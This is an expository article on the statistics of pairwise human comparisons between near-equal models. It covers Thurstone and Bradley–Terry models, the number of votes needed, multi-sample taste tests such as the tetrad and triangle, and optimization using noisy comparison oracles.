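# Human comparisons of near-equal models: how accuracy falls to chance, and what choosing then costs

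## Votes, margins and the number of judgments needed

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two candidates and picks the better one. We call each candidate a model, whether it is a soft drink, a chatbot or a formula for predicting prices. People use the method because most find it easier to choose between two things than to put a number on either. Psychologists and chess statisticians took it up in the 1920s. Wine tasters and examiners have used it since, and people who build AI systems use it to rank chatbots.

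Judges make more mistakes as the models get closer in quality. Nearly everyone recognizes a much better model, but when two models are almost equal, each judge's choice is close to a coin toss. Whoever runs the comparison then has to pool a great many judgments to detect the small overall preference, and can calculate fairly exactly how many are needed.

A vote is one judgment of which of two models is better, with ties not allowed. The win probability, p, is the chance that a vote goes to a given model. The margin, m, is the distance of p from one half, so a win probability of 0.55 means a margin of 0.05. If one model is in fact better, accuracy is the chance that a vote goes to it. A near-tie is a pair with a margin of 0.10 or less, the cut-off that Lee (2026) uses for human ratings of AI output in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*

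### Where the errors come from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone began from the fact that an observer who sees the same pair twice often gives two different answers. Thurstone concluded that the impression an object makes varies from one look to the next. The impressions made by a handwriting specimen, for example, vary around a most common value, and Thurstone called their standard deviation the specimen's discriminal dispersion. The observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment, so a slightly better specimen loses whenever random variation in the impressions outweighs its lead.

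The law itself, as Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, wrote it out, is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the judge's scale, d₁ and d₂ are their dispersions, r is the correlation between the two errors, and x₁₂ is the observed share of votes converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. A positive correlation reduces the noise in the comparison. For example, a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, and that shared error cancels. With equal dispersions and r = 0.75, the noise in the difference is half what it would be with uncorrelated errors.

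Thurstone's simplest case assumes that r is zero and the dispersions are equal, so S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142·x₁₂, measured in dispersions. A specimen that wins 60% of votes is then about 0.36 dispersions ahead, and one that wins 55% is about 0.18 ahead.

Thurstone took the errors to be normal. If they follow a Gumbel distribution instead (a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many small random influences, where the normal curve describes their average), the algebra comes out neater. Let the utility gap, g, be how much better one model is on the judge's own scale before any noise, and let judge noise, γ, be the scale of the random error, smaller for a more expert judge. The better model's win probability is then

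p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/γ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It is often written as p = π₁/(π₁ + π₂), where each π is a positive "strength"; the two forms agree if g/γ is the difference between the logarithms of the strengths. Hamilton and colleagues note that the normal and Gumbel versions usually fit real data very similarly.

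The formula depends only on the ratio g/γ, so halving the judge's noise has the same effect as doubling the gap between the models.

At g = 0 the win probability is one half, and the curve's slope with respect to g/γ is one quarter, so m ≈ g/(4γ) for small gaps. The approximation is good across the whole near-tie range: at g/γ = 0.4 it gives a margin of 0.100, compared with the exact 0.0987. The margin shrinks in proportion to the gap, so the judge remains better than chance at any nonzero gap. Thurstone suspected that people may fail to act on very small momentary differences in impression. If they guess in those cases, the margin drops by a constant factor but stays proportional to the gap.

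### Counting the votes

Suppose n people vote independently. The share of votes for the better model has mean p = ½ + m and standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n), which is close to 1/(2√n) near a tie. With 100 votes, the standard deviation is about 0.05. If the margin m is also 0.05, the worse model ties or wins in nearly one run in five.

The usual standard of proof has two parts. The tester should declare a difference between two truly equal models no more than 5% of the time, in either direction, and that puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations from one half. The tester should also have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference (this is the test's power), which requires the average share to lie a further 1.28 standard deviations beyond the threshold. Together:

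m = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n), and so n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4m²) ≈ 2.63/m²

Lee recommends this formula for planning human evaluations. In Lee's example, the win rate in a small pilot is 0.56, so a proper test needs about 731 votes. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page on factory defect rates in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a slightly fuller version that uses the scatter at the actual win rate instead of approximating it by the scatter at a win rate of one half. At g/γ = 0.4 the fuller version gives 266 votes and the short formula gives 270, and the difference gets smaller as the margin shrinks.

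| Gap relative to judge noise (g/γ) | Win probability | Margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.099 | about 270 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.050 | about 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | about 4,200 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed. The margin halves with the gap, so the scatter must halve too, and because scatter falls only with the square root of the number of votes, that takes four times as many. For a gap g and judge noise γ, the number of votes needed is n ≈ 42·(γ/g)². Using better judges with half the noise therefore cuts the number of votes to a quarter.

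Small tests of close models therefore usually fail to detect a difference. With a margin of 0.05 and 100 votes, the tester gets a statistically significant result about one time in six. "No significant difference" is then very weak evidence that the models are equal, and Lee argues that inconclusive human evaluations of AI models often provide only this weak evidence.

The formula is also a best case. It leaves out ties, which give no direction, and it assumes that the votes are independent. Lee works out what happens if every pair of votes shares a little error. For a margin of exactly 0.05, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the requirement from 1,051 votes to 1,174. A correlation of 0.001 puts the target out of reach altogether, because the shared part of the error never averages out. It leaves a scatter of about 0.016 however many people vote, and the test needs a margin 3.24 times as large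 as the scatter, or about 0.051. (This is a pessimistic calculation, since it treats all the votes as one cluster.)

### Why a cleverer test does not help much

One might hope to beat the inverse square with better statistics. The obstacle is how little there is to learn from one vote.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. It is the average amount by which an observation favours the true hypothesis over a rival, on a logarithmic scale. Take the rival to be "the models are equal". A vote for the better model is p/½ = 2p times as likely under the truth as under the rival, and a vote for the worse one is 2(1−p) times as likely. Taking logarithms and averaging over the votes that actually occur gives

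D = p·ln(2p) + (1−p)·ln(2(1−p)) ≈ 2m²

D depends on the square of m because votes for the two models nearly cancel. A vote for the better model adds about 2m to the evidence and a vote for the worse one subtracts about 2m. The two kinds of vote are almost equally common, so the average gain per vote is only of order m². Lee shows that D lies between 2m² and 2.25m² for any margin up to one quarter.

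Evidence from independent votes adds up, so n votes supply about 2nm² in total. Lee also proves that, for any test, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss is at least ½·exp(−total evidence). The standard above allows 5% and 10%, or 15% together, so the total evidence must be at least 1.2. For the three gaps in the table, that takes at least about 60, 240 and 960 votes. The ordinary test uses a little over four times as many, so there may be some slack in the constant, but the number of votes needed still quadruples each time m halves.

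Stopping early can reduce the number of judgments needed. In a sequential probability ratio test, the tester updates a running total of the evidence after every observation and stops once the total crosses a preset upper or lower bound. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for deciding between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, calculate how many observations sequential testing saves when measurements are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the experimenter knows the two averages and only has to find out which belongs to which, the sequential test needs about 2σ²/gap² · log(1/δ) observations, where δ is the allowed chance of a wrong answer. The best fixed-size test needs about four times as many,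 8σ²/gap² · log(1/δ). But people comparing two new models do not know the averages in advance, and Kaufmann and colleagues show that without that knowledge the advantage disappears for normal measurements once δ is small.

### Accuracy and preference rate

A tester can use this arithmetic to calculate how many votes it takes to establish that people tend to prefer B. The calculation doesn't depend on either model being right, so it can't show whether B deserves to be preferred.

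Thurstone described the proportions in his law of comparative judgment as "merely proportions of similar judgments", not proportions of correct answers. He contrasted them with Weber's law, which holds that two physical magnitudes must differ by a constant ratio for people to tell them apart with a given reliability. An experimenter who asks someone which of two weights is heavier can check the answers on a scale, so the share of correct answers is an accuracy. No such scale exists for two handwriting specimens, or for two chatbot replies to a request for a poem, so the share of votes is a preference rate.

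The difference matters in practice when judges share a bias. Suppose B is better by 0.2γ, but all the judges favor some feature of A by 0.4γ. Votes then go to A 55% of the time, so accuracy is 0.45. A majority of about 1,060 votes will very probably favor the wrong model, and collecting more votes makes this error more likely.

A preference rate of one half is ambiguous too. It may mean that every judge finds the models hard to separate, or that half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Thurstone saw this problem when extending the law from one observer who judges a pair many times to a group whose members each judge it once. The extension seemed safe to him as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudice.

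Accuracy is well defined when there is a true value to compare with. Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, assume such a value and define a model's utility as minus the distance between its prediction and the truth. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the chance that a judge picks the closer model. In their example, a manager sees two predictions of what buyers would pay for an electric car. Cao and Bayati describe the choice as easy when the predictions are $52,000 and $41,000, and as close to guessing when they are $46,000 and $44,000.

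That is right for most true values, but not if buyers would really pay 46,500 dollars. The predictions of 52,000 and 41,000 are then equally wrong, and the votes split evenly although the predictions are 11,000 dollars apart. A near-tie can therefore arise between very different models that are about equally far from the truth, as well as between similar ones.

In the same paper, Cao and Bayati use the term "label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy" for a ratio. It compares the noise in direct numerical answers, or labels, with how well judges can still tell two candidates apart near the truth.

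## A rater and two similar products: counting the trials

So far, each vote has compared two items. Product testers such as food companies and streaming services often show a rater several samples at once, and they can ask different kinds of question about them. Their products also get harder to tell apart over time, because the obvious improvements come first and later ones are smaller. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2022), in *On the number of trials needed to distinguish similar alternatives*, worked out how many trials each kind of question needs when the new version is barely better than the old.

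Suppose a company wants to compare two colas. It pours s glasses of the stronger cola and w glasses of the weaker one, and gives them to a rater in an unknown order. "Stronger" here means only that raters score it higher on average. The set of glasses is a slate, and one rater's answer about one slate is a trial. The rater's impression of each glass is the cola's base score plus Gumbel noise, independent for each glass. Chierichetti and colleagues set the judge noise γ to 1, so the utility gap g is simply the difference between the two base scores. (For any other noise level, replace g with g/γ.)

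They consider four tasks for the rater: ranking all the glasses, naming the k-th best, naming the top k in no particular order, or splitting the glasses into two equal groups without saying which is better. The tester must use many such answers to decide whether the two colas are identical or differ by g, with a chance δ of error.

### The formula

For the first three questions, as g approaches zero, the smallest sufficient number of trials approaches

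trials = C · inverf(1 − 2δ)² / g²

The function inverf is the inverse of the error function, and it converts the allowed error probability into a distance on the normal curve. For δ = 0.05 its square is about 1.353. C depends only on the question and the make-up of the slate. With N = s + w glasses in total, and H(N) standing for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, it is 8(N − 1)/(s·w) times one of these factors:

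| Question | Factor |
|---|---|
| Rank all N | N / (N − H(N)) |
| Name the k-th best | (N − 1) / (H(N) − H(N−k) − 1)² |
| Name the top k | k / ((N − k) · (H(N) − H(N−k))²) |

With one glass of each cola, all three questions amount to "which is better?", so they should have the same answer. H(2) is 1.5, each factor is 4, and C = 8 × 4 = 32 for all three questions.

At g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a plain pair therefore needs 32 × 1.353 / 0.01, or about 4,330 trials. The vote-count formula gave about 4,200 for the same gap, with slightly different allowances for error. With a 5% error on each side, that formula becomes (1.645 + 1.645)²/(4m²), which also gives about 4,330 at m = g/4.

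The formula has no unknown constant in front, which is unusual for results of this kind, so a tester can use it to choose between tests. If one question needs twice as many trials as another at some small gap, it needs twice as many at every smaller gap and for every δ. The tester can multiply the number of trials by the cost of one trial to find the cheapest test, which stays the cheapest at any error probability.

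C also contains s·w in its denominator, so the best slate is always half strong and half weak. With 100 items, a slate of one strong item and 99 weak ones needs about 25 times as many trials as an even split. Chierichetti and colleagues find the even split somewhat surprising for the question "which is best?", where one might expect a single strong item to stand out among many weak ones.

### Slates of four

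Here is what the formula gives for slates of two strong and two weak items, again at g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Question | C | Slates needed | Samples tasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 32 | about 4,330 | about 8,660 |
| Rank all four | 12.5 | about 1,690 | about 6,780 |
| Name the worst of four | 15.3 | about 2,070 | about 8,300 |
| Name the top two of four | 17.6 | about 2,390 | about 9,540 |
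| Name the best of four | 32 | about 4,330 | about 17,320 |

Compared with the pair test, ranking four glasses cuts the number of slates by more than 60%, but the number of glasses drunk by only about a fifth. Naming the top two takes more glasses than the pair test. If recruiting a rater is expensive and pouring another glass is cheap, larger slates are attractive. If each glass takes the rater a fixed time, only the full ranking saves much time, and it is also the hardest of these questions to answer. Longer rankings continue to help, but under this model no ranking brings the number of glasses below half of what pairs require.

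A rater who names the best of four items gives no more information than one who names the better of two. Under Gumbel noise, when half the items come from each product, the top item comes from the stronger product with probability exactly 1/(1 + exp(−g)), the same as for a single pair, however many items there are. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) contains a similar result for ranking many items. When raters name only the winner of each subset, the minimum number of trials doesn't depend on the subset's size, but having them rank the top m makes learning m times faster.

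Naming the worst item works better because Gumbel noise has a long tail of high values, so a mediocre glass quite often comes first by luck. Very low values are rarer, so last place is stronger evidence of a weaker product. The middle places are much less informative because strong and weak items are almost equally likely to end up there. C is about 104 for the second-best of four and about 2,600 for the third-best.

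K-Sort Arena, a platform for ranking image and video generators, already asks each voter to order the outputs of four models. *K-Sort Eval* (2026) reports over 1,800 votes for images, "resulting in more than 10,800 pairwise comparisons", since four items make six pairs. But the six comparisons aren't independent, because they all come from the same four impressions. By the mathematics behind C, a ranking of four is worth about 3.8 independent comparisons if the models are nearly equal and the noise is Gumbel. The 1,800 rankings would then be worth about 6,900.

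The calculation so far assumes that a rater judges each of four samples as sharply as each of two, which is doubtful with food. Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, list sensory fatigue, adaptation and memory as reasons why a fourth sample might blur the difference. They measured a smaller difference with four samples than with three, although the four-sample test was still more powerful. Because the number of trials varies with 1/g², naming the top two of four loses its advantage over a pair, counted in slates, once the extra samples shrink the gap relative to the noise by about 26%. A full ranking loses its advantage at about 37%.

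Sensory scientists have argued about this trade-off. They call naming the top two of four the Specified Tetrad test. Ennis and Jesionka advised against it because its theoretical advantage over a pair was slight and the noise from two more samples could cancel it. The advantage is larger in the table, where the tetrad needs 45% fewer slates. Scoring probably explains the difference. If the tester records only whether the rater picked both strong samples, the advantage in the Gumbel model falls to about 9%. The rest comes from distinguishing half-right answers from completely wrong ones.

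Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2013), in *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test*, then ran a large comparison of the two tests and found the tetrad significantly more sensitive. Taken at face value, their results imply that one tetrad would be more powerful than two pair tests, which involve the same amount of tasting. They say that such a strong claim needs confirmation. Still, the extra samples evidently don't always do the harm that the critics feared.

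### Questions without a direction

The fourth question, splitting the slate into two groups, takes far more trials. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that it needs at least on the order of 1/g⁴, even if the tester only has to be right two times in three.

Raters are equally likely to put the two new glasses together and the two old glasses together whether the new cola is better by g or worse by g. Changing the sign of g only swaps the roles of the two colas, and raters never indicate which group is better. The chance of a correct split is therefore a smooth curve that is symmetric around zero. Such a curve is flat at zero, so for small gaps the chance rises with g² instead of g.

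A rater who guesses how to divide four glasses into two pairs is right a third of the time, because there are three ways to do it. If two glasses are strong and two are weak, with a gap of g between them, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance of a correct split at about 1/3 + 0.148g². At g = 0.1 that is 33.48%, compared with 33.33% for guessing. Detecting such a small excess takes about 1.1 million trials, around 460 times as many as when the rater names the top two of the same four glasses. The number of trials is still inversely proportional to the square of the excess, but the excess is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap multiplies the number of trials by 16.

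The triangle and duo-trio tests, two of the most common in the food industry, don't tell raters which attribute to judge. In the triangle test, a rater gets three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. In the duo-trio test, the rater gets a reference sample and decides which of two others matches it. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, contrasts these with directional tests, in which the instructions name the attribute, such as sweetness. A rater who knows to look for sweetness can pick the sweetest sample. Without that instruction, the rater has to compare the distances between samples, which is less effective.

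Rearranging Christensen's duo-trio formula for normal noise shows that the chance of a correct answer is ½ plus twice the product of two margins, each proportional to the gap. When the gap is small, that product is very small. At a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, a rater is right 52.8% of the time when asked which of two samples is sweeter, but only 50.09% of the time in a duo-trio test. With a 5% error allowed on each side, the first test needs about 3,400 trials and the second about 3.2 million.

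Undirected tests need many trials even when the difference is fairly large. For a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Christensen calculates that a triangle test needs 297 trials, while a directed pair test needs fewer than 30. Testers still use undirected tests because they often can't name in advance the attribute that will differ. A new recipe may change the taste in a way that testers would miss if they asked only about sweetness.

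### Film and book ratings

Chierichetti and colleagues checked the formula on published ratings of films and books. They estimated C from the ratings for 11 tests with slates of two to four items, then compared the resulting order of the tests with the predicted order. The two orders matched except for two small deviations for films and one for books.

The two datasets were skewed in opposite directions. Gumbel noise described the film ratings well, but a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, with the long tail at the bottom, fitted the book ratings better. That reverses the advice about naming the best or the worst. With noise like the book ratings', C for four items is 15.3 for the best and 32 for the worst. A tester who already has some ratings can check which way they are skewed before choosing the question.

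Chierichetti and colleagues also varied the gap, g, because the theorem strictly covers only gaps close to zero. Across several datasets, most tests stayed within 3% of the predicted dependence on g. The split test did as badly as the theory implies, needing at least 30 times as many trials as the other tests in every case and 2,000 times as many in some. For slates of four, by the calculation above, the split test needs roughly 4.6/g² times as many trials as naming the top two, so ratios of 30 and 2,000 would correspond to gaps of about 0.4 and 0.05.

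These results are good evidence that the formula holds for realistic distributions of opinion. They are weaker evidence about raters comparing the items in an actual slate, because the ratings already existed and nobody had to compare four films at one sitting. The tasting experiments provide more direct evidence about that.

### What the count assumes

The exact constants depend on Gumbel noise. Chierichetti and colleagues see no similar way to derive a closed formula for normal noise, even as the gaps shrink to zero. The choice of noise distribution matters little when a rater compares only two products, but the twofold difference between naming the best and naming the worst comes entirely from the skew of the Gumbel distribution.

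The theorem also assumes that trials are independent and raters are interchangeable. Lee's calculation for pairwise votes showed how quickly a small shared error can make a near-tie impossible to resolve, and larger slates don't prevent this. Differences in ability between raters are a milder problem. Christensen considers it hardly ever plausible that all raters are equally good at telling products apart, but notes that unequal ability doesn't produce extra false alarms in a test for any difference. If the products are identical, even the best taster can only guess. But unequal ability may reduce the chance of detecting a real difference.

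The number of trials also depends on the hypothesis being tested. In the theorem, the two products are either exactly equal or differ by a known amount in a known direction. A tester who doesn't know which cola might be better has to guard against false alarms in both directions, which raises the number of pair trials from 4,330 to about 5,200. A tester who is sure that the colas differ by 0.1, and wants only to know which is better, needs about 1,080.

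Testing for exact equality also makes little sense, because two different recipes are almost never exactly equal and a large enough trial will find some difference. A company that switches to a cheaper ingredient usually wants to show that any difference is too small to matter. Christensen describes similarity tests for this purpose, in which the tester assumes that the difference is large and looks for evidence against it. In one example, the tester runs 100 duo-trio trials to show that a rater has less than a one-in-three chance of really perceiving the difference. The test succeeds 96% of the time if the products are identical, but only 38% of the time if the true chance is one in five, which is still well below the limit.

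## Tuning a design by comparisons alone

In the tests so far, the tester had two fixed products and wanted to know which was better. An optician fitting lenses also has to decide which lenses to compare. The patient looks through one lens, then another, and says whether the second is better or worse, without scoring either. The optician uses the answer to choose the next pair. Hearing aids can be fitted the same way.

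A design x is a list of d adjustable settings, and its loss f(x) measures how bad it is on the judge's own scale. The optimizer, a person or a program, has T votes to find the design with the lowest loss. The value gap between two designs is the difference between their losses, and it corresponds to the utility gap g. As the search succeeds, the candidates get closer in quality, so more comparisons become near-ties.

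### Three kinds of judge

A comparison oracle is a formal stand-in for a judge, defined by the probability that its answer is correct. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, distinguish three types:

- An exact oracle is always right.
- A fixed-floor oracle is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, say 0.6, however close the two designs are.
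- A fading oracle is right with a probability that depends smoothly on the value gap and falls to one half as the gap closes.

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are both fading oracles.

Even exact comparisons reveal only how designs rank. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives three very different loss functions: the distance from the best design, the logarithm of one plus that distance, and a function with a sudden jump. All three rank designs by their distance from the best one, so an optimizer who sees only exact comparisons cannot tell the functions apart.

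Repeating questions makes a fixed-floor oracle nearly exact. If the optimizer asks the same question k times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2km²), where m is the margin. For a search that needs 10,000 correct answers and may fail with probability 0.05 overall, about 610 repetitions per question are enough at a margin of 0.1. That is a lot of repetition, but the number is the same for every question. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, use this argument to extend a fast method for exact oracles to fixed-floor ones.

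Richtárik and Mahran also point out that the argument doesn't apply if accuracy falls to one half as the two values meet, because accuracy then has no floor above one half. At a margin of 0.1, 610 votes suffice, but a margin of 0.01 takes 61,000, and any number of repetitions chosen in advance will be too few for some close pairs. They leave the smallest achievable number of comparisons in this case as an open problem.

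Theorists like the fixed floor because it makes proofs easier. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026) call it potentially optimistic in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, since comparisons are usually most ambiguous near ties. The fading oracle better describes a patient choosing between two almost identical lenses.

### How fast the error can fall

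Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, cover both noisy types with one condition. Up to some cap, the judge's margin must satisfy

margin ≥ μ · |value gap|^β

The constant μ sets how accurate the judge is overall, and β sets how quickly the margin shrinks near a tie. The guaranteed margin is fixed if β = 0 and proportional to the gap if β = 1.

They assume that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature that stays between a positive minimum and some maximum. Then they ask how far above the lowest possible loss the best method must expect to end up in the worst case. With d settings and T votes, the answer is at least of order

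- exp(−c·T/d) if β = 0, where c is a constant
- (d/T)^(1/(2β)) if β > 0

With a fixed floor, the bound means the excess loss can shrink by at most a constant factor with each further batch of votes. At β = 1 it falls no faster than √(d/T), so halving it takes at least four times as many votes, and at β = 2 it takes at least sixteen times as many.

Normally distributed noise gives β = 1. In Thurstone's simplest case, where each impression has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, the margin is the area under the standard normal curve between zero and gap/(σ√2). For a small gap, this area is nearly a rectangle about 0.4 high, so the margin is about 0.28·gap/σ.

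A noise distribution with a sharper peak at zero makes the rectangle taller for small gaps, so the margin shrinks more slowly as the gap narrows. Jamieson and colleagues show that such "spikier" noise can produce any β between 0 and 1. A judge with such noise usually makes tiny errors and occasionally a large one.

### Why no method can do better

The proof replaces the search with an easier problem, in which the optimizer is given a finite list of bowl-shaped functions, one of which is the loss. The functions differ only in where their lowest point is. These lowest points are corners of a small d-dimensional cube, and the optimizer may compare only designs inside that cube. The list can contain at least 2^(d/8) functions even if any two of the lowest points must differ in at least an eighth of their coordinates.

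Let G be the largest value gap between any two designs in the cube. If the judge is no better than the condition guarantees, no vote has a margin above μG^β. The evidence from a vote is proportional to the square of its margin, so each vote supplies at most order μ²G^(2β). Picking one bowl out of 2^(d/8) takes total evidence of order d, so T must be at least of order d/G^(2β). A wrong pick leaves the optimizer with an excess loss of order G, and solving for G gives a loss of order (d/T)^(1/(2β)).

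When β = 0, shrinking the cube doesn't make the votes less informative. The number of positions the optimizer can distinguish therefore grows exponentially with T/d, which gives the exponential bound.

Jamieson and colleagues prove the same √(d/T) limit for optimization with numerical scores, if each score has a fresh random error. In this worst case, replacing noisy scores with votes doesn't change how the excess loss depends on T. Noisy measurements of the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each setting) would allow it to fall faster, as 1/T.

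They also give a method that comes close to these limits. For β > 0, it is worse than the lower bound by a factor of d, ignoring logarithms. The method picks a setting at random, searches along it for the best value, and repeats each comparison until the answer is statistically clear. An exact tie would make it repeat a comparison forever, so it compares more than two points. A loss function with a minimum curvature can't have the same value at three equally spaced points, so at least one pair differs by enough to detect. For example, if the best value is 0 and the loss is the squared distance from it, the points −1 and 1 tie with a loss of 1 each, but the next equally spaced point, 3, has a loss of 9.

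Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, replace this line search with a form of gradient descent. Their method takes on the order of ε^(−2β) votes to bring the excess loss below ε for bowls with a minimum curvature, which matches the 2012 bound, and ε^(−4β) for bowls whose bottom may be nearly flat. At β = 1, halving ε therefore takes four times as many votes in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second.

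### How far apart to place the candidates

The optimizer has some control over the value gap, because it depends on where the two candidates lie. Take a single setting with squared loss, f(x) = (x − x*)², where x* is the best value. Let the separation Δ be the distance between the two candidates, and let the midpoint error e be the distance from their midpoint to x*. Expanding the squares gives

value gap = 2eΔ

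For example, if the best lens has a power of −2.0 dioptres and the optician shows −2.6 and −1.6, the losses are 0.36 and 0.16. The gap is 0.20, which is 2 × 0.1 × 1.

For a Bradley–Terry judge with noise γ, the margin is then about eΔ/(2γ), and the optician needs about 10.5·γ²/(eΔ)² votes to learn which side of the midpoint the best lens is on. The table uses γ = 1 and the same standard of proof as before.

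| Midpoint error e | Votes if Δ stays at 1 | Votes if Δ = 5e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 270 | about 270 |
| 0.1 | about 1,060 | about 4,200 |
| 0.05 | about 4,200 | about 67,000 |

With a fixed separation, votes grow as 1/e². If the separation shrinks in proportion to the error, they grow as 1/e⁴. The natural habit of comparing the current favorite with a slightly adjusted version is therefore very wasteful here. The optician should keep showing two lenses a full dioptre apart, one too strong and one too weak, and ask which is less bad. (This assumes that the patient judges two blurry lenses as sharply as two good ones, which may not be true.)

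The first column doesn't contradict the 2012 bound, because the bound's proof rules out wide pairs. The proof lets the optimizer query only inside a cube that shrinks as T grows. Under that restriction, the excess loss at β = 1 can't fall faster than 1/√T. The excess loss is e², so T must grow at least as fast as 1/e⁴, not 1/e².

Shamir noticed this about the 2012 bound while studying noisy scores in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012). Shamir's method estimates the gradient from the score of a random point at a fixed distance from the current design. For a quadratic loss, that estimate is right on average even when the point is far away, and distance makes it less noisy. The excess loss then falls as d²/T, so in one dimension T grows as 1/e².

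Shamir also proved that the advantage disappears for bowl-shaped functions in general. If the curvature is known only to stay between two limits, the best achievable excess loss is of order √(d²/T), even on a domain of fixed size. The shrinking cube alone therefore doesn't explain the slow rate.

An asymmetric loss shows why. Suppose a lens that is too strong by x dioptres has a loss of x², and one that is too weak by x has a loss of 2x². Votes on a pair one dioptre apart then split evenly when the midpoint is 0.086 dioptres too strong. An optician who takes an even split as the sign of success would stop there, and more votes wouldn't correct the error. The error is proportional to the separation, so the only way to reduce it is to bring the lenses closer together as the search proceeds, and the number of votes needed then grows as 1/e⁴ again.

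If the curvature changes gradually instead of jumping at the bottom, the error is proportional to Δ². The separation then only has to shrink as the square root of e, and the number of votes grows as 1/e³.

### Estimating a slope from fading votes

The same two exponents appear in Chen and colleagues' results on how many votes it takes to estimate a gradient. The gradient at the current design shows an optimizer which way to move all d settings at once.

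Votes reveal how quickly the vote share moves away from one half as a second design moves away from the first. Chen and colleagues call this rate the comparison gradient. It points in the same direction as the true gradient, and for a Bradley–Terry judge it is the true gradient divided by 4γ. Votes don't reveal the true gradient itself, because they depend only on the ratio of the value gap to the judge noise.

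Their estimator works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction.
2. Take a step of length h in that direction and ask the judge to compare the new design with the current one.
3. Record the direction with a plus sign if the new design loses and a minus sign if it wins, and multiply it by d/(2h).
4. Repeat with new directions and average the results.

A short step makes each vote close to a coin toss, and the variance of one record is about d²/(4h²). A long step biases the average because the slope changes along the way. Getting within ε of the comparison gradient (in root-mean-square terms) takes about d²/(2h²ε²) votes, with h small enough to keep this bias below about ε/2. If we know only that the slope changes at a limited rate, h must be proportional to ε, and the number of votes is of order d²/ε⁴. If the curvature also changes at a limited rate, h can be proportional to √ε, and the number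 of votes is of order d²/ε³.

Chen and colleagues prove that no method based on fading votes can improve on these orders, even one given the exact formula for the judge's accuracy. Their proof uses losses that slope at an unknown angle near the current design but return to the same level far away. Comparing distant designs reveals little about the angle, and nearby designs have small gaps, so using wide pairs cannot get around the limit.

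With an exact oracle, finding the direction of the gradient takes only about d·log(1/ε) comparisons. In a method described by Richtárik and Mahran, the optimizer finds a setting with one of the steepest slopes, then measures every other slope against it by bisection. To compare two settings, it turns one up and the other down and asks the oracle whether the result is better. It adjusts the proportion of the two changes until they cancel, with each answer halving the remaining range. This search closes in on a tie, where a fading oracle is least reliable.

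The table shows the size of the difference for ten settings, with all constants left out.

| Precision ε | Exact oracle, direction only | Fading oracle, smoother loss | Fading oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 46 | 100 million | 10 billion |

These numbers are for one gradient, and a search needs many. The method of Chen and colleagues takes on the order of d²/ε⁶ votes to reach a design where the comparison gradient is smaller than ε, or d²/ε⁵ for the smoother losses. Making a fresh estimate with precision ε at each of about 1/ε² steps would take the same order of votes.

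El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues study a simpler search, which tries a random change and keeps it if the judge prefers it. Let k be the number of directions in which the loss varies, which may be far fewer than d. With a fixed margin m, the search takes of order k/(m²ε²) votes to bring the average gradient down to ε. If the judge's accuracy falls to chance near ties, it takes of order k²/ε⁴ votes.

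That second figure, which looks better than d²/ε⁶, assumes that the judge gives a confidence score between −1 and 1 with each answer. Near a tie the score is usually close to zero, so uncertain answers add little noise to the total, whereas a plain vote counts fully even when the judge is guessing. By the same arithmetic, the search would need on the order of k³/ε⁶ plain votes, which has the same power of ε as the result of Chen and colleagues. If judges can report their confidence honestly, it may be well worth asking for it.

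### Reading the size of a gap from the noise

How often a judge changes their mind between two designs indicates how much better one is, because changes of mind are rarer when the gap is large. If the judge always gives the same answer, the comparisons show only which design is better.

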